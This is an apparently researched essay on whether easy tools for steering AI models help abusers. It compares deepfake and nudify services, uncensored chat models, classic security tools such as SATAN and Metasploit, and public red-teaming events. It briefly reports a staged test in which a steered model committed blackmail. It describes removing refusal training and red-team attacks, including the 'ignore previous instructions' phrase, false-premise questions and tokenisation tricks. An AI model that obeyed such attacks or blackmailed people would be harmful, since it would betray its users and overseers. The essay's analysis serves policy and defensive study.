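Researchers can measure how often auditors succeed because the researchers plant the faults themselves. It is harder to measure how much an easy tool helps abusers, who rarely publish their results. There is still countable evidence for two kinds of tool: image generators that produce sexual pictures of real people, and chat models that people have modified to stop refusing harmful requests. Most of these tools have no feature browser or sliders, but they give some idea of what happens when a task that used to take skill takes almost none.

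### Image models of real people

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. People made fake nudes with photo-editing software long before AI image generators existed, but each picture took some skill. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied variants of open image generators that users had adapted to depict a specific person. Online tutorials claimed that making a variant took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. People could also download existing variants instead of training their own.

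The Oxford researchers first collected every variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. There were 34,439, with 14,908,183 downloads between November 2022 and December 2024, an average of about 433 each. The 100 most popular accounted for only about a tenth of the downloads, so demand was spread over a very large number of victims. Of the top 100, 97 depicted women. The tag also covered people who were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

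The researchers then checked 15,349 variants of two popular model families by hand, on both Civitai and Hugging Face. The paper reports that 2,083 depicted identifiable people, although its own rows add up to 2,081. The error doesn't affect the main finding that 96% of these variants depicted women. More than 90% of them were on Civitai.

These figures measure supply and downloads. A single download might produce thousands of images or none, and Hawkins and colleagues generated no images for ethical reasons. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had the tag "nude". Those shares probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags.

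Uploads jumped in August 2024, when an open model called Flux came out. Flux made better pictures and was also easy to customise, so the study can't separate the effect of easier customisation from that of better pictures.

### Nudify services and their victims

"Nudify" websites don't even require users to download a model. The user uploads a photo of a clothed person and gets back a fake nude. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 such websites, with more than 40 million unique visitors a month in total, though someone who visits two sites may be counted twice. On 1 April 2026, 163 appeared to be reachable from the UK, and only two of those verified that users were adults.

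Phone apps offer the same service. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could access 135 apps with nudify features. People have downloaded these apps 5.5 billion times, but that total counts every download, whether or not the person used the nudify feature.

Surveys of victims give more direct evidence of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The true share could be higher, since victims don't always find out. The report also warns that there is no comprehensive data on how common and how severe such harm is, partly because people are reluctant to report it.

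Figures for schools are less consistent. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. 404 Media, citing a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives figures of 40% for students and 29% for teachers, which may include deepfakes that weren't sexual. Many students may have heard about the same picture, so neither survey measures the share of students who were victims.

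### What platforms and laws achieved

Hugging Face's rules banned depictions of people without their consent, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 variants there. Civitai's rules at the time covered the sample pictures that uploaders displayed but not the variants themselves. Stricter enforcement seemed to work where Civitai tried it. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no variants designed to produce photorealistic images of minors.

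App stores have struggled because developers hide what their apps do. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), summarising a WIRED investigation, describes more than 400 connected apps and domains that posed as everyday services such as language lessons. A server decided whether each user saw the innocent version or the explicit one, so a reviewer could test an app and find nothing wrong. Apple removed 19 of the apps, but removal doesn't necessarily disable an app. The Tech Transparency Project found that removed nudify apps still worked on its test phones.

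In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to post intimate images without consent, including deepfakes. CBS News reported that the best-known marketplace for sexual deepfakes closed days after Congress passed the act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) concluded that the wider trade survived. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found ten nudify services present on mainstream platforms in the two weeks after the act passed.

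The act mainly targets publishing images, but nudify sites sell a way to make them. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to let victims request removal. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) reports that the commission warned 12 sites under this requirement. Suing the operators has also had some success. San Francisco's lawsuit led to two settlements and shut down 11 websites in California, according to Indicator.

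The European Union went further and banned the tools themselves unless they have adequate safeguards, with fines of up to €35 million. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) that nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still reachable from at least two EU countries. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier Ban* (2026), eight of the ten removed clothing, six undressed the figure completely for free, and the only safeguard was a box that users ticked to confirm consent. The test took place in the ban's first days, before regulators had much time to enforce it.

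Pressure on the companies that supply deepfake sites might achieve more than pursuing the sites one at a time. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) covers a study by Morgan, Farid and Nightingale, who identified 88 sites hosting sexual deepfakes, 38 of them dedicated to them. The dedicated sites relied on ordinary companies for hosting, security certificates, advertising and email. An image service needs customers to find and pay it, which gives authorities something to act on that they don't have with a model file on somebody's own computer.

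### Chat models without their safety training

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have a model's weights can undo that training. They can then share the modified model, and others can use it without knowing how the training was undone.

Three studies have tried to count these modified models on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories by September 2025, with at least 43.1 million downloads in total. By comparison, a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. The number of downloads may exceed the number of users, because one person can download the same file many times. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count may include some models whose makers never meant to remove safeguards.

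*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models and found that new ones rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original modifications and 8,164 repackaged copies published between January 2024 and March 2026. The three counts overlap, so adding them together would count some models more than once.

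The copies make the models hard to remove. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies elsewhere persisted. Three accounts had published 52% of all the copies, so moderators could reduce the number of new ones by focusing on a few accounts.

Until late 2025, modifying a model took working knowledge of its internals. Then someone released a tool that reduced the job to one command, and 10a Labs recorded a rise in new originals from about 89 a month to about 338. The tool produced a little over half of the later output. The remaining 150 or so a month had no recorded link to it and still well exceeded the old rate, so the tool probably explains much of the increase but not all of it. However, some uploaders didn't state their method and may have used the tool too.

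10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended modified models. Their growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the one-command tool appeared. The timing matched improvements in a service that makes models easy to install. For designers of no-code interfaces, this suggests that convenience for the end user matters more than the number of models available.

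An AI classifier labeled 411 of the applications (25%) explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or malware. It labeled the rest ambiguous. Nobody checked these labels by hand, and an application's stated purpose doesn't show that anyone used it to cause harm.

### Measured compliance and feared harm

Modified models usually comply with unsafe requests, as their makers advertise. Sokhansanj gave 50 such requests to 20 modified models, which complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Smaller models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. But a reply counted as compliance even if it only partly went along with the request, so these rates don't show whether the answers would have helped a criminal.

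Evidence that uncensored chat models have caused harm is much weaker than it is for image generators. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* explains that developers can't monitor models that run on people's own computers, so it relies on anecdotes. Several social media users said they had used modified models to make pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research an attack. These are the users' own claims, and an ordinary search engine might have given them the same information.

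Modified models also have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulating terrorist attacks for law enforcement. The developer of one modification tool told NPR that a few companies shouldn't decide what is acceptable. This argument for letting people study and use models freely applies equally to the people most likely to do damage.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. It notes, however, that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so. The censuses weaken the point about skill, because users can download a model that somebody else has already modified. The report suggests judging each release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology, but warns that small additions can build up into a large total.

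How much harm a modified model could do depends on how capable the original was. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The models' safeguards barely hindered the tests.

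AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", because monitoring and bans are impossible once weights are public. But AISI's longer tests used simulated networks without active defenders, so they measured what a model can do under favourable conditions, not how many attacks criminals have carried out with AI models.

### What a steering page adds for an abuser

Instead of using a page of labelled sliders, an abuser could therefore download a model that already complies with most harmful requests. The page is worth using only if it is easier, faster, more powerful or safer for the abuser than the downloaded model.

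A steering page is easier to start with, since it needs only a browser, while a modified model usually needs suitable hardware and some software. But once the modified model is running, its user can just type a request, while the user of a steering page has to find the right feature and a workable strength. Some people can also use a modified model without installing anything. 10a Labs found 110 projects that referred to putting modified models behind bots in a messaging app.

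Steering is also quicker for a first attempt. The most common repository size in Sokhansanj's census was 15.8 gigabytes, which takes about 21 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. After the download, a private model has the advantage because it has no hourly limit and can run inside other software. For someone planning large-scale fraud, it would save far more time than the download took.

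A public page can offer stronger models than an abuser's cheap laptop can run, which may be its main advantage for that person. In the 10a Labs census, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, while Neuronpedia has run demonstrations on a model with 70 billion. Hosted alternatives were scarce in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found just one modified model among 529 on a large commercial marketplace. But anyone willing to pay can rent a computer, and the models on Neuronpedia are open-weight, so steering them there doesn't give access to any capability that was previously unavailable.

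An abuser who wants to hide their activity is much better off downloading a model than using a website. Neuronpedia saves steering results and Goodfire's preview had filters, but a model on a private computer leaves no record with any operator.

A downloaded uncensored model probably also produces better text than a steered one. Sokhansanj cites earlier research in which removing safety training did little damage to a model's general performance. Steering often damages the text. Some damage doesn't ruin an insult, but it may break code or make a letter to a fraud victim unconvincing.

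These comparisons suggest that pages for steering ordinary open models add a small risk, mostly from casual users who won't install anything, but the comparisons are indirect. A direct test would give the same harmful requests to an unmodified model, a steered one and a modified one, and have people rate whether the answers were usable. Neither census did this or covered steering websites, so their figures can't show how often people abuse such pages.

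### Does interpretability research help abusers?

A more serious argument on the other side concerns knowledge more than websites. According to 10a Labs, one major method of removing safety training came from published research on how models represent refusal. The researchers wanted to understand why models refuse requests, and other people used their findings to prevent refusals. 10a Labs attributes more than half of the new originals in early 2026 to the one-command tool, which automates this method. Interpretability research has therefore already contributed to the supply of modified models.

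A steering page could speed up the next case. Visitors without programming skills can try features quickly and share what they find, and a programmer could build a successful setting into a model that anyone can download. Steering could do more than remove refusals. Anthropic's "desperation" feature made a model commit blackmail in a staged test, and a similar setting might make a model more manipulative towards a fraud victim than removing its refusals would.

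The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that removing a model from hosting platforms is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although determined ones can still find copies. If a little extra effort deters casual users, a page that removes that effort could attract them. The growth of nudify services makes this plausible, since people could already fake nudes with editing software and the websites mainly saved them the work.

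There are good replies to most of this. The knowledge about refusal spread through papers and code, so closing a web page wouldn't have stopped it. People could also undo safety training before that research existed, so some modified models would have appeared anyway. The same knowledge has helped defenders, for example with the experimental safeguard that Neuronpedia invited visitors to attack. Nudify sites meet a known demand with a finished result at the press of a button, whereas a slider makes an uncertain change that the user still has to turn into something useful.

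That last difference could disappear if a host offered a tested "never refuse" button, or let an AI agent find the settings for any behaviour the user described. The risk would be even greater with a closed model more capable than any downloadable one, because an abuser couldn't download an equivalent instead.

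## SATAN, Metasploit and Firesheep

Computer security professionals were arguing over easy-to-use tools decades before anyone built a web page for steering AI models. Since the 1990s, researchers have released programs that reduce skilled work to a few clicks, and critics have warned that these would help intruders more than defenders. Researchers can now check some of those warnings against records of break-ins.

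In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner doesn't allow. An exploit is code or a set of steps that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a correction that removes the flaw.

### SATAN

SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, was a free program that scanned a network for known vulnerabilities. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, two security programmers, released it on 5 April 1995. It displayed its results in a web browser and explained how to fix each flaw. It found flaws without exploiting them, so it was closer to a reading interface than a steering interface.

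Every flaw that SATAN looked for was already public. But the information was hard to collect, and in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to find it, as *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) explained on the eve of the release. One industry newspaper compared the release to mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes.

Farmer had joined the computer maker Silicon Graphics a few months earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired* reports that the company came under considerable pressure to discipline Farmer, and dismissed him. In *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), Farmer says a vice-president and some lawyers told him he could give the program only to the company's customers, turn it into a product or drop it. He says he refused and left.

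On the day SATAN was released, Silicon Graphics published a list of patches for the holes that the tool would scan for, and CIAC (1995), a US government computer security team, passed the list on. An easy-to-use tool had therefore pushed a manufacturer to tell its customers how to fix known flaws. It is much less clear how many customers installed the patches. Richard Pethia, who managed the CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of break-ins, told the US Senate in 1996 that organisations often left available patches uninstalled because the work was too slow or too complex for their staff.

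The feared wave of attacks did not appear at once. Two days after the release, Klaus (1995), in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, mocked the warnings and gave practical reasons why intruders would avoid the program. It needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time, and intruders would have to install other software on a hijacked machine to run it, which the owner might notice. Klaus had a reason to belittle SATAN, since he sold a rival scanner and advertised a new version with more checks in the same message. CERT had already issued an advisory about his scanner in 1993, which weakens the case that SATAN gave intruders something new.

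The yearly figures fit Klaus's view but don't prove it. The CERT Coordination Center recorded 2,341 incidents in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, a 3% rise after a 75% rise the year before. *Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998) reconstructed the incidents from the same records and found a slight fall between those two years. Scanners appeared in only 2.6% of the incidents from 1989 to 1995, although the records often omitted the tools an intruder had used. CERT had other explanations for the slower growth. Victims were reporting to newer response teams or handling incidents themselves, and its own staff had got better at recognising when several reports belonged to one large incident.

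Attacks on NFS, a system for sharing files between computers, did increase that summer. The CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (1995) describes a large rise and says that programs to automate these attacks had become widespread. SATAN examined NFS too, according to an earlier CERT advisory, so it may have helped some intruders choose targets. But the July summary doesn't mention SATAN, and programs that carried out the attacks are a more likely cause than a tool that listed weaknesses.

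SATAN did Farmer and Venema no lasting harm. Farmer went back to Sun Microsystems and later did security research with US defence funding. Venema became best known for Postfix, a mail program.

### Metasploit and Armitage

Metasploit, which H. D. Moore created in 2003, is a free collection of exploits that share one set of controls. The user picks an exploit, chooses what should run on the target if the exploit works, and enters the target's address. Previously, a tester had to write each exploit or find one of uncertain quality.

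Metasploit resembles a steering interface more than SATAN did, because it can exploit a vulnerability rather than only report that a machine may have one. A successful exploit proves that the machine is vulnerable, which gives a security team a much stronger argument for an urgent repair but also gives an intruder a way in.

Companies already sold similar products to customers who could afford them. *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* (Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, 2007) cites a survey that ranked Metasploit fifth among all security tools, when no other new tool had reached the top 15. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in October 2009, and Metasploit comes installed on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, according to a summary by the Swiss university EPFL.

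Metasploit became a standard tool largely because organisations hire penetration testers to attack their networks with permission. A customer who can repeat the attack with a free program doesn't have to take the tester's report on trust. Metasploit also stays current. Its large community converts new public exploits into modules extremely quickly, sometimes within hours, according to *Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013). Rich also quotes "HD Moore's Law", which the security researcher Josh Corman formulated in 2011: "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit".

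In 2010, Raphael Mudge released Armitage, a graphical front end for Metasploit that showed computers on a network as icons and suggested exploits to try on them. He intended it for security staff who understood hacking but didn't use Metasploit every day. It made testing easier to learn and demonstrate, but was less useful for running a large criminal operation. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier point out that Metasploit's own graphical interface was awkward for attacking many machines, while the typed commands were easy to automate. The same is probably true of a steering page, where a slider works well for exploring one model but someone who wants ten thousand fraudulent letters would prefer a script.

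### Whether published exploits increase attacks

Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, used CERT's records from 1996 to 1999 to compare the timing of successful break-ins with when a flaw was disclosed, a patch was released and a ready-made attack script appeared. They chose the four flaws with the most incidents: one in phf, a web program for looking up staff details; two in a widely used mail server, which are hard to separate in the records; and one in BIND, which translates internet names into numerical addresses.

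| Flaw | Details public | First known script | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| phf | 5 February 1996 | June 1996 | Rose sharply from August 1996 and continued until November 1998 |
| Mail server, first flaw | 2 March 1997 | 1 May 1997 | Continued for a year or more, counting both mail flaws |
| Mail server, second flaw | July 1998 | 16 July 1998 | Produced a second wave |
| BIND | 8 April 1998 | Almost two months later | Lasted about six months |

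They concluded that automation, more than disclosure, set off widespread break-ins. Exploiting the phf flaw took almost no skill even without a script, since an intruder only had to request a specially written web address. Yet the vast majority of reported break-ins came after the script, which suggests that a packaged attack attracts people who wouldn't bother to assemble an easy one themselves. The growth of nudify sites followed a similar pattern.

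The script also limited what its users did. The phf flaw let an intruder run any command on the server, but the script copied a file of passwords, and most reported phf incidents went no further than that. Arbaugh and colleagues infer that many intruders ran the script without understanding it. Novices who use a packaged tool may therefore do mostly what its designer made easy. For casual misuse, a steering page's suggested features and default settings could matter more than its full range of controls.

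The study covers only the flaws with the most break-ins, so it can't show how often a published script leads to none. It also can't fully separate the effect of a script from that of growing publicity. Its evidence on patches is stronger. For each flaw, a patch was available at least a month before break-ins were reported, and installing patches promptly would have prevented almost all the break-ins.

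Ramirez-Silva and Dacier looked for Metasploit's effect directly. They used four years of data from honeypots (decoy machines that record attacks) at about 50 sites in 30 countries. They ran Metasploit's exploits against a honeypot of their own and recorded the traffic. About 19,000 groups of attacks resembled this traffic, but many had nothing to do with Metasploit, so they kept only about 700 groups whose activity peaked near the date when the matching exploit came out.

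Attacks in these groups peaked one day after release and mostly stopped within another day or two. Some began before the official release. The researchers had expected attacks to rise and fall more slowly, as word spread gradually among unskilled attackers. They concluded that a small number of organised people were trying each new exploit almost immediately on machines around the world.

Their method makes that conclusion less certain. They discarded any group that peaked more than five days from a release, so the main analysis could have missed a slow spread among novices. They partly addressed this with a looser filter, which required only that a group first appear near a release. The 80 additional groups it found also came in short bursts. The total number of attacks was also small, partly because such simple decoys mostly record attackers who scan large parts of the internet.

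The largest figure comes from a 2012 study by researchers at the security company Symantec. eWeek's *Cyber-Attackers Speeding Up Exploits of Known Software Flaws* reports that attacks on some flaws increased by a factor of up to 100,000 soon after details became public. These were zero-day flaws, which attackers were already exploiting before the public knew of them. Such attackers usually keep to a few chosen targets to avoid discovery, so the starting number can be tiny, which makes the factor very large. Disclosure also brings technical details, publicity and criminal toolkits at around the same time, and the factor doesn't show how much each contributed.

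These studies indicate that published attack code probably leads to more attacks on unpatched machines. Their findings differ on whether novices or organised groups carry out most of those attacks. None estimates how many attacks publication prevented by prompting owners to install a patch, so they can't show whether publishing does more good than harm.

### Cobalt Strike

Raphael Mudge also launched Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for professional testers, in 2012. It simulates an intruder who has already entered a network and wants to stay there and move between machines. Its current owner, Fortra, vets customers before selling them a licence. Criminals got around this by using cracked copies, modified to run without a licence. In April 2023, Microsoft linked ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

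Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group obtained a US court order on 31 March 2023 to disrupt the servers controlling the illegal copies. In June 2024, police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency gave internet providers in 27 countries a list of 690 addresses linked to criminal use. Within the week, 593 of them (86%) were offline. Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years.

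This is a substantial result against software that already existed in many copies. But the 80% figure comes from the vendor and leaves out well-hidden copies. Some criminals also moved to similar tools, such as Sliver and Brute Ratel, so attacks of this kind may have fallen by much less. The crackdown worked as well as it did because a stolen copy of Cobalt Strike has to communicate with a server on the internet, which investigators can find, whereas an uncensored chat model can run on a laptop without contacting a server.

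### Firesheep

Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser, let people on an unprotected network take over a stranger's account with a click. *Firefox Firesheep Extension Exposes Dangers of Lack of Encryption* (Prince, 2010) reported that Eric Butler and Ian Gallagher presented it at a security conference in San Diego on 24 October 2010.

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a short piece of text that identifies the session. The browser sends the cookie back with every request. Many sites encrypted the login page but not the pages after it, so anybody on the same open wifi network could copy the cookie and act as that user. Firesheep collected the cookies and displayed the accounts they belonged to.

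Specialists had known of the problem for years. Krebs on Security (2010) quotes a McAfee researcher who said that people had been discussing it since at least 2003 and that Firesheep did nothing new except show it graphically. Butler and Gallagher also wrote in *Firesheep, a day later* (2010) that notable tools for such attacks already existed. In a talk that December, *Firesheep* (2010), they said their motive was that companies had ignored the problem for years, although HTTPS, which encrypts the whole connection, had existed since 1994. Richard Esguerra of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and a co-author expected people to extend Firesheep quickly to more sites.

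Facebook then began offering HTTPS as an option in January 2011. Twitter did the same in March and started turning HTTPS on by default that August. Graham Cluley's *Twitter starts rolling out HTTPS by default* connected the default setting with an attack on the actor Ashton Kutcher. Someone had hijacked Kutcher's Twitter account at a conference, possibly with a tool such as Firesheep, and posted a message in favour of encryption. By early 2012, Twitter had finished the change, Cluley reported.

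It is harder to say how much of this was due to Firesheep. Gmail had made HTTPS the default in January 2010, nine months before the add-on appeared, so the move had already begun. Facebook had another strong reason to act, because around the end of 2010 it discovered large-scale password theft in Tunisia. Facebook's HTTPS was still optional when Twitter began its change, and most third-party apps didn't run for users who turned it on, according to eWeek's *Twitter Joins Mandatory HTTPS Club*. Facebook didn't finish making it the default until 2013. Encryption took longer still to reach the wider web, and free certificates and browser warnings did much to spread it.

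Firesheep probably brought forward some decisions, perhaps by months, at a few companies that already knew what to do. Conditions were favourable because the fix existed, a handful of companies could apply it for hundreds of millions of people, and anyone in a café could see the problem. In the meantime, users were exposed to having their accounts hijacked. Nobody can say how many accounts people hijacked with Firesheep, because a request made with a stolen cookie looks much like a normal visit to the website that receives it.

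### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI models have since made it easier to find and exploit flaws. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws called PHP2Shell. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that advanced AI found them before attackers did. Researchers had used models from OpenAI and Google in the audits that uncovered the flaws.

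*5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) explains that the researchers had planned to publish the details together with the patches, but the information leaked early. Several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before any patch was available, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). Administrators had neither the month's grace that Arbaugh and colleagues found in the 1990s nor the four months between the disclosure and the first known script in the phf case.

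Website operators around the world took services offline. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that these shutdowns were precautions, not evidence that the sites were hacked. It also reports that AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the repairs. Five days after the patches, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. The same day, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a further flaw that could let attackers run code remotely and would not get an emergency patch.

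The early result narrowly favoured the defenders. They had found the flaws first, a security team was ready to release the fix, and operators were willing to take their own sites offline. Owners who missed the news or couldn't go offline faced attackers who also had AI models to help them.

### Access by application

Anthropic has responded to this problem by offering one underlying model in two forms, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

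Fortra also vets its customers, but those customers run Cobalt Strike on their own computers, where someone can copy and crack it. Mythos runs on servers that Anthropic controls, so a customer has no copy to leak, and Anthropic can close an account it sees being misused. To use Mythos, a criminal would have to steal the model, hijack an approved account or deceive Anthropic when applying for access.

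Some legitimate testers lose access under this arrangement. A freelance researcher or a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software may find it harder to qualify than a security company, though flaws in small projects can affect many people. Anthropic also decides who is trustworthy, much as Goodfire did when it reserved the most sensitive features for approved safety researchers. The restriction is useful only for a limited time if open-weight models keep closing the gap, which AISI put at four to seven months for hacking in mid-2026.

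### How far the comparison extends to AI models

The closest match to SATAN's users is an organisation that runs its own copy of an open-weight model. Like a network administrator in 1995, it has full access to the system and can act on what it learns, but may lack the skill to examine it. If a no-code tool helped a hospital find that its chatbot gave worse advice to poorer patients, the hospital could retrain, restrict or replace the model without the original developer's help.

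The comparison is weaker for open-weight models in the hands of abusers, mainly because of incentives. Server owners install patches to protect their machines, so a security flaw becomes less useful to intruders as more owners update. Someone who uses a model for fraud has no wish to install a version that refuses, so an uncensored model remains just as useful to them. Nobody can recall a released model either, but this is a smaller difference because old software also stays in use after a patch is released, as the two and a half years of phf break-ins show.

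Software flaws also usually have a more definite fix. The PHP flaws had reference numbers, severity scores and a security team responsible for fixing them. Anthropic's finding that a "desperation" feature made a model commit blackmail doesn't identify a faulty line to rewrite. Suppressing the feature might affect other behaviour, and a similar feature might still lead to blackmail. Some faults in models have a definite cause, such as the single neuron behind Goodfire's drink-driving example or the mistranslated training data behind Claude's replies in Russian. But correcting those causes required access to the model's weights or training data, and visitors to a public page have partial access at most.

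Firesheep suggests that an easy tool can also serve as a public demonstration. Butler and Gallagher needed no access to Facebook's or Twitter's internal systems because the flaw was visible from outside. A page that let anyone compare a closed chatbot's answers to a rich and a poor customer could put similar pressure on the chatbot's developer without access to the model's activations. However, the developer would need to know how to fix the problem. Website owners in 2010 could adopt a method that was already 16 years old, but no established method reliably removes flattery or bias from a model without side effects.

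Most successful security testing also differs from outside audits of AI in that the testers have permission. Before writing SATAN, Farmer worked at Sun, where, if he asked first, he could legitimately break into thousands of the company's machines, including the chief executive's workstation. Penetration testers have contracts with the owners of the networks they attack. An outsider who probes a closed chatbot without permission or a contract depends on the law or the company's goodwill for protection.

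## Public red-teaming and legal protection for uninvited testers

Companies sometimes give the public permission to test their models. In August 2023, eight developers let visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attack their language models. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale AI supplied the testing platform. Participants needed no code because they attacked the models with words, as Michigan Public (2023) reported from the event. For two and a half days, the event removed the skill and access barriers, but only for black-box testing.

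### What the crowd found

The organisers set 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a US law. Participants submitted a conversation when they thought they had succeeded. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but the totals above give 42%.

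Success varied widely by topic. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates of 76% for faulty maths and 61% for invented geography, but only 20% for getting a model to excuse human rights violations. The article treats 2,702 as the total number of submissions rather than the number accepted, so it isn't clear what total these percentages are based on. The percentages also don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because people submitted only the conversations they thought had worked.

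Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Questions with a false premise worked much better. One contestant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot described the country's large reserves, although Qatar isn't a significant producer. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the summary of the event's report, adds that users who sounded authoritative could get a model to agree with false claims. People could easily cause such errors without meaning to. This evidence is useful to a journalist who wonders whether models flatter their users, and testers gathered it without examining any activations.

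The results took almost eight months to appear, and Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) dates their release to 3 April 2024. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied systems with extra safety layers. The data didn't show which company's model had produced each reply, so readers couldn't tell whose model had failed or check later whether that company had repaired it. The summary suggests that companies use the conversations as a benchmark, but it doesn't mention any repairs.

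### Later exercises

The 2024 event had a new goal, to find major flaws in a language model instead of one-off jailbreaks, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes the event as a large-scale attempt to put proposals for reporting AI flaws into practice.

A report from the conference, quoted in Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, claimed that public red-teaming "is not possible" because the documentation of what models should do is fragmented. This claim is too strong for obvious faults, such as a leaked card number. But a tester can't show that a model breaks its developer's promises if the developer never clearly made any.

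The *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, covers a smaller exercise held in January 2026. It was less open than DEF CON because institutes in 14 Asia-Pacific countries nominated the testers, a group of more than 80 that included linguists and sociologists. The testers had three hours to extract protected information from seven simulated applications, each presented in both English and a language of their region. Everyone solved at least one challenge in each language, but only six people solved them all.

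The English and regional-language halves differed most on attacks that exploited how a model splits text into tokens. These succeeded in 22% of attempts in English and 53% in the regional languages. Attacks that disguised the tester's intent succeeded 48% of the time in English and 59% in the regional languages. Appeals to social or cultural norms succeeded more often in English (38%) than in the regional languages (26%). The regional figures are averages over all the countries and may hide large differences between languages.

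A company that tests only in English could therefore miss faults that a Khmer or Burmese speaker would find. Many non-programmers have language skills that many AI specialists lack. IMDA published its report recommending remedies within five months, but the applications were simulations, so there was no product in use to repair.

Fewer people complete red-teaming tasks as the tasks get harder. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a contest with 504 registrants, of whom 217 actively participated. Among active teams, 98.2% finished the introductory task and 34.1% finished the last one.

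### Testing without an invitation

Someone who suspects a fault in a commercial chatbot usually hasn't been invited to test it, and doing so may break the company's rules. Terms of service typically forbid users from making a model produce harmful material, but a tester has to try this to learn whether the safeguards work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains how these rules and two US laws can deter researchers.

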